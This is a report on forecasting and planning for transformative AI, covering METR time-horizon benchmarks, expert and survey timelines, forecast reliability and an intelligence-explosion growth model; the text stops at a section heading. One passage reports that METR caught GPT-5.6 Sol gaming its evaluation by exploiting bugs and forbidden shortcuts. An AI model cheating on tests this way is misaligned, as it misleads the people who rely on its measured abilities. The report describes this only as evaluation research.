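# Transformative AI within ten years, and whether societies and firms can plan for it

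## What it means to plan for transformative AI within ten years

AI is transformative if its effects on the economy and society are broad and practically irreversible. Many forecasters think there is a real chance it will arrive within about ten years. Building a high-voltage power line or training a medical student to become a specialist also takes roughly ten years. Planning for transformative AI therefore means starting slow work now, even though nobody knows when it will arrive and people disagree about what form it will take.

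This report takes its definition of transformative AI from *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), which distinguishes three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper calls a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it with whatever will, knowledge and resources it had. Other writers set a higher threshold. Holden Karnofsky's original 2016 definition required a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two people can therefore agree about what the technology will do and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

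Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effects. It is AI that performs most or all cognitive work at or above human level, though definitions again vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Some forecasters cited in the review require AGI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour.

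Transformative AI could arrive before AGI. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI development scenarios, gives the example of a specialised system that revolutionises how people produce and distribute energy.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts often merge three events that can happen years apart. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms and individuals use the capability in ordinary products and workflows. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

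Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, lies between the first event and the last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay may be shorter for AI. Software spreads through cloud services almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable systems might help to deploy themselves. Convergence Analysis also expects that the gap could be short, especially if transformative AI consists of agents that pursue their own goals. Nobody has observed such agents transform an economy, so the argument gives a reason to doubt the historical estimate but does not provide a new one.

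Which event a planner should watch depends on the policy. A dangerous capability can do harm as soon as one group has it, so Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to when the capability first exists. Labour and education policy can follow effects in the economy, which usually leaves more time to observe and adjust.

### The lead-time test

Compressed change is change that would once have taken several decades but happens within about ten years. Whether anyone can prepare for it depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time runs from the decision to make a preparation until that preparation is working. Warning time runs from a clear sign that a change is coming until it arrives.

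A preparation for transformative AI helps only if it can be completed before the technology arrives. A planner who starts today has all the remaining time, while one who waits for a clear sign has only the time between that sign and the arrival, which may be much shorter. When the arrival date is uncertain, the chance that a project started now will be ready equals the chance that the remaining time exceeds the project's lead time. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving within eight years must therefore accept a 30 percent chance that an eight-year project started now will finish too late.

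The figures below are rough, and they differ between countries.

| Preparation | Typical lead time | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| New money in a national budget | 1.5 to 2.5 years | US federal agencies start preparing requests about 18 months before the fiscal year opens, then spend the money during it |
| A major law | 3 to 6 years | The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021; it entered into force in August 2024, with most duties due later |
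| A high-voltage power line | 5 to 15 years | Route planning and permits, then construction |
| A medical specialist | 9 to 12 years or more | Medical school, then postgraduate training |

If work starts now and ten years remain, most of these can pass the test, though some only barely. With two years of warning, only the budget has a chance. The test is a little too strict, since a power line that opens late still carries electricity and a law passed late can still govern what remains. The test also allows for doing the slow parts early, because an organisation that already holds the permits needs less time once the sign comes.

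Planners face deep uncertainty about T, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Individual forecasters may give an 80% interval, the range of dates between their 10th and 90th percentiles, but these intervals conflict. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

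Several planning tools do not require a predicted date for transformative AI. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than as a prediction. A robust measure does acceptably well across many such futures. A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts an action or a review. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated AI capability appears, whenever that happens. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own. They argue that planners should then revise any assumption that depends on a long timeline.

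### Measuring a moving capability

Triggers depend on measurement, and AI capabilities change faster than most institutions assess them. Four leading developers released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment first published in January 2025, needed two interim updates before its next edition.

The best-known attempt to put the pace on a single scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages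 the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness of the curve and h the 50% horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon therefore measures difficulty. It does not give the time an AI spends working, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

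METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
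| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. For example, the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered the estimates for GPT-4. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

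The intervals in the table widen because the test is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also found that the horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden shortcuts. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

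On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about one work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though these figures are second-hand. The models did much worse on open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

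That weakness limits how useful METR's time horizon is to planners outside the software industry. METR's main tasks are mostly self-contained software work that is easy to score automatically. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons there grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

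Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. This objection casts more doubt on the estimated time horizons than on how fast they are growing. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grows with the length of the task would distort both the horizons and the doubling time.

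### A three-year plan

Suppose an organisation adopts a three-year plan at the end of 2026, when the leading models have a horizon of about 40 hours, meaning they can complete, half the time, a software task that takes a person one work week. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold by the end of the plan, to 1,400 hours, or eight months of one person's full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold, to 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Both figures are extrapolations, and small errors in the doubling time compound into very large errors in the projected horizon.

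The recent past gives some idea of the range. A three-year plan written when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 would have ended just after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 200 times as long as GPT-4's. Given the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate alone, that factor could be anywhere from 90 to 1,100. Shorter forecasts have also fared poorly. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. The horizon of a work week reported in November is at about her 80th percentile, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

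Economic effects may grow much more slowly than these rates, partly because test tasks differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The 50% horizon on this work therefore seems to be a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks at the time. Results also varied by activity, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing certain kinds of code.

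The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that horizons on real work are shorter than the benchmark implies and are growing more slowly. The evidence that they are shorter is strong, but whether they are growing more slowly depends on the success rate used. At a success rate of 80 percent, Naam finds much slower growth from June to October. But OpenAI's agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at low success rates the length of task they could manage at least doubled in seven months.

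When AI succeeds only some of the time, someone must find and repair the failures, and a failed week-long task takes longer to check than a failed ten-minute one. Most jobs also involve other people and require knowledge of the workplace that a newcomer lacks. The work left to people then limits how fast the whole process can go. If AI did half the hours in a production process instantly while people did the other half at their old speed, output would double. A further hundredfold growth in the time horizon would not raise output further until AI took over part of the remaining half. Institutions must also buy the systems, reorganise around them and settle who is liable for mistakes, and each step takes time.

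A planner therefore has to guess how fast the technology will develop and how fast its effects will follow. People have made such guesses before. Hospitals planned for AI that reads scans, governments for pandemics, legislators for AI products that did not yet exist, and civil servants for several AI futures at once. Grid operators, labour ministries, companies and the AI developers themselves have faced versions of the same problem. Each case raises the same three questions: what the planners assumed about the change and its date, how long the preparation took from decision to working result, and what happened.

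## Forecasts of transformative AI by the mid-2030s

Several groups publish forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human ability. Their central dates range from 2027 to 2098, depending on who makes the forecast and what exactly they are forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the institute's latest dates for AGI. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed academics in machine learning since 2016. It collected answers for its most recent round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),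 an article in the Hungarian press, reports the results. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions, and the dates below come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave new forecasts in April 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised them in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them again in November. The philosopher Toby Ord gives his own probabilities, and reports Kokotajlo's, in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (2026).

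| Forecaster | Date made | What the forecast is of | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
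| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | – |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a set of language, exam and game tests | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI: one system that passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 | – |
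| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | 2026, before August | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 | – |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
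| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | End of 2028 | – |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | – |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | – | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |

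### How the forecasters reached their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looks the most cautious about AGI. Its median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The panelists also did not forecast AGI directly. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so anyone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than their own. After critics objected to its handling of similar questions, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, which had presented guesses about what panelists would later say as plain probabilities.

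AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The responses also predate the first model to reach a time horizon of one hour.

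The AI Futures Project builds mathematical models. In August Lifland and colleagues combined three ways of dating the automated coder, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They trusted uplift most. If U is the uplift, their simplest version assumes that U − 1 doubles at a fixed interval d. The wait until an automated coder is then

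d × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast (an uplift, U, of 2), that U − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. U − 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028.

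Nobody has measured these inputs well. METR estimated the uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study but considered that too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. Starting from 1.2 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by almost a year, and starting from 4 brings it forward by eight months. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave much the same date, but he had guessed the parameters for each, and the team concedes that its existing views may have influenced such guesses. The agreement therefore adds less confidence than agreement among three independent methods would.

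### Definitions and dates

AI Impacts asks its survey respondents about two milestones that sound almost identical. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median dates for machine intelligence and full automation were 2059 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2047 and 2116 in 2023, and 2042 and 2098 in December 2024. The gap between the two has narrowed from 105 years to 56.

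There should be almost no gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation". Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it also requires economic deployment, but AI Impacts' definition concerns only whether such machines are possible. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things computers already do, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. A planner who quotes only one of these dates omits a forecast that differs by half a century.

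Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range instead of a median. It pools the forecasts for tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting a 20 percent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

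Forecasters give much earlier dates when asked about AI's effects instead of its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to about a 70 percent chance of change at least on the scale of electricity, the usual comparison for transformative AI. The superforecasters' answers add up to about 66 percent. The scale is loose, and panelists may mean different things by "comparable to electricity", but the same experts who date AGI to 2050 think transformative AI is likely by 2040.

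### Forecasts since October 2026

Several forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that news outlets disagree about which dates he gave earlier in the year.

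The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't include a definition of AGI, so nobody will know how to score it. AI researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 of them in which 22 percent said it does, while 52 percent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that experts could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived long after some of them think it has.

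The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In November, Lifland and colleagues used these figures to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent, even under their most aggressive model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

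This revision depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be far below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from the autumn's company data, arguing that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind AI 2027's projections.

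People inside the industry also expect far more from AI than those outside it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the study originated. Among the adults, 39 percent expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the staff. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Much of the disagreement about jobs therefore seems to come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's staff see new systems early, but they also do work that suits AI unusually well and have a stake in the company's success.

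### How reliable the forecasts are

Nobody can yet check these probabilities against the actual arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test calibration, that is, whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

Older predictions of human-level AI give little reason for confidence in new ones. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever that was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the latest AI Impacts survey, 18 years after the survey, falls in the same range. But the 2016 median was 45 years away, so the forecast date has come closer instead of staying the same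 number of years away.

Short-run forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The table combines some of his results with those of the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
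| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI systems reached it in July 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
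| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI Impacts' respondents, about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, which mathematicians have not fully validated |

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the Olympiad forecasts in a tournament it began in 2022. The time-horizon forecast became outdated even sooner, because METR published the 3.1-hour result while the institute's survey was still open. Leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

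These misses do not show that the AGI dates are too late by a similar margin. They mostly concern mathematics, coding and sales, where AI has advanced quickly, while the institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasts of economic effects have also been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he scores his own forecasts as too slow along with everyone else's.

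AI 2027 is a harder test because it predicts a sequence of events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same team, estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. It judged that the scenario's chapter on the automation of coding had described early 2026 well. It found no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026. The scenario's largest error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI. Its revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, although the team chose the measures and graded its own work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models, as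 happens in climate science.

Forecasters also change their minds often. Those who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made the change. Yet the median for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. This suggests the group kept reacting too slowly, although different people answered each time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) avoids this problem by following individuals. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The changes can be large compared with the time left. The November revision moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027.

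Forecasts can change what they predict. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. A company that persuades investors that AGI is close can raise the money to build it sooner. Warnings can delay it. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and its members want governments and companies to slow it down. If they succeed, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and that alone would not show that the forecast was wrong.

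### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of debating whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many forecasters are also very unsure of their own estimates. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

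Kokotajlo is a leading proponent of short timelines, but his distribution, as Ord reports it, is also broad. He considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27 percent chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord thinks that people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five, and will dismiss the forecaster when the named year passes without transformative AI. Ord's own distribution has the same shape but extends further, with a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within three years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century.

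One objection is that some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since mixing forecasts of different milestones produces a wider spread than anyone's real uncertainty about one of them. New evidence can also justify a narrower view, and the AI Futures Project believes METR's report is such evidence. But the same team said in August that better modelling had made it somewhat more confident, and less than three months later it abandoned the dates it had forecast. Such a quick reversal supports Ord's advice, even if the new dates prove right.

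Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not erupt, because experts consider that outcome credible too. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably will not happen until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

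Ord recommends that governments prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least ready then. But he also defends slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect still keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Slow projects should also depend less on present circumstances, since by 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president and today's leading AI companies may no longer lead. Zvi, who expects much faster change than Ord does, similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

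### The chance of being too late

Kokotajlo's distribution can be used to quantify the lead-time test. The figures date from 2026, before the August and November revisions, and concern AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. Ord divides them by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for everything later. The chance that a programme finishes too late is the sum of the probabilities up to its completion.

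| Programme ready in | Chance of being too late | Example, if work began in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029, when the current term ends | 28% | A new budget line, or a very fast law |
| January 2033, one term later | 28% + 35% = 63% | A major law that takes over six years |
| January 2037, two terms later | 63% + 13% = 76% | A medical specialist, or a typical power line |

How much a programme gains from finishing earlier depends on how much probability the forecast assigns to the years saved. Finishing in January 2029 instead of January 2033 lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, while finishing in January 2033 instead of January 2037 lowers it by only 13. A planner who accepts this distribution should therefore spend the most on speeding up programmes that could then finish within the next two or three years.

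A programme with a 76 percent chance of being too late can still be worthwhile. It has a 24 percent chance of being ready in time, compared with 72 percent for a programme that finishes in January 2029. If each is useful only when it is ready in time, the slower programme must be three times as valuable to have the same expected benefit. Some investments in education or infrastructure may be that valuable, and many would be worth having even if AI arrived first.

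The result also depends on whose probability distribution the planner uses. Under Ord's, a five-year programme has about a 20 percent chance of being too late, and one that finishes in 2038 has a 50 percent chance. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply a higher risk. If there is a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, a programme ready in January 2029 has at least that chance of being too late, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

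All these calculations measure the time until a capability exists, but a programme for displaced workers doesn't need to be ready until employers use the technology widely. If wide use came four years after the capability, a programme ready in January 2033 would have a 28 percent chance of being too late, instead of 63 percent.

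## Whether a century of change could fit into a decade

Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and much less about how fast everything else would change afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the boldest detailed answer, that a hundred years of technological progress would probably follow within ten years.

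"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a decade that starts soon after AI systems together match the research ability of all human researchers, rather than in 2025. The paper considers that milestone likely within twenty years and possible within ten. To illustrate the pace, it imagines every discovery and upheaval of 1925 to 2025 happening by 1935. In that scenario, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War would last about seven months.

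### The growth of AI research effort

The argument starts from the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year.

That estimate combines several trends. Developers increase the computing power they use to train the largest models about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability falls at about the same rate, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies each year. The stock of chips available for running models also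 grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the total number of copies can grow about 25-fold (10 × 2.5).

They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, dividing an annual increase of 2,400 percent by one of 4 percent. Comparing doublings per year instead gives a ratio of about 80, which is still enormous.

When AI supplies only a small share of research effort, its growth hardly affects the total. Suppose AI supplies 1 unit of effort and people supply 100. A year later the figures are 25 and 104, and a year after that they are 625 and 108. Total effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and more than fivefold in the second, although AI's contribution grows 25-fold in both. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an abrupt change once AI can substitute for researchers.

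To work out how much extra effort a compressed century needs, they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another, and β is 2.4 because ideas become harder to find. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Making technology grow ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold jump in effort, followed by growth of 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty. Over ten years, effort must rise about 620-fold.

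They compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Average growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

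In the model, even the conservative scenario would produce over 300 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. With that margin, modest errors in the growth rates hardly affect the conclusion, which depends much more on whether extra thinking can keep replacing the other things research needs.

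### Software, technology and industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three accelerations. One is a software explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, and the improved AI then finds further improvements without more chips. Progress can slow again if, for example, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

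A technology explosion is the compressed century, in which AI speeds up research across many fields. It doesn't require a software explosion, and the conservative scenario doesn't include one.

An industrial explosion would follow if robots could do nearly all skilled physical work, including building more robots and factories. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. If three-quarters of automated factories built a copy of themselves every two years, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to build the first capable robots.

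Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar prediction for a single field in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the essay. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one (excerpts in *From Machines of Loving Grace*).

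Amodei's prediction is harder to fulfil in one respect, because it concerns a field that depends on experiments with living things. MacAskill and Moorhouse average across all research, so they could be right even if medicine made no progress, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

### Institutions at their old speed

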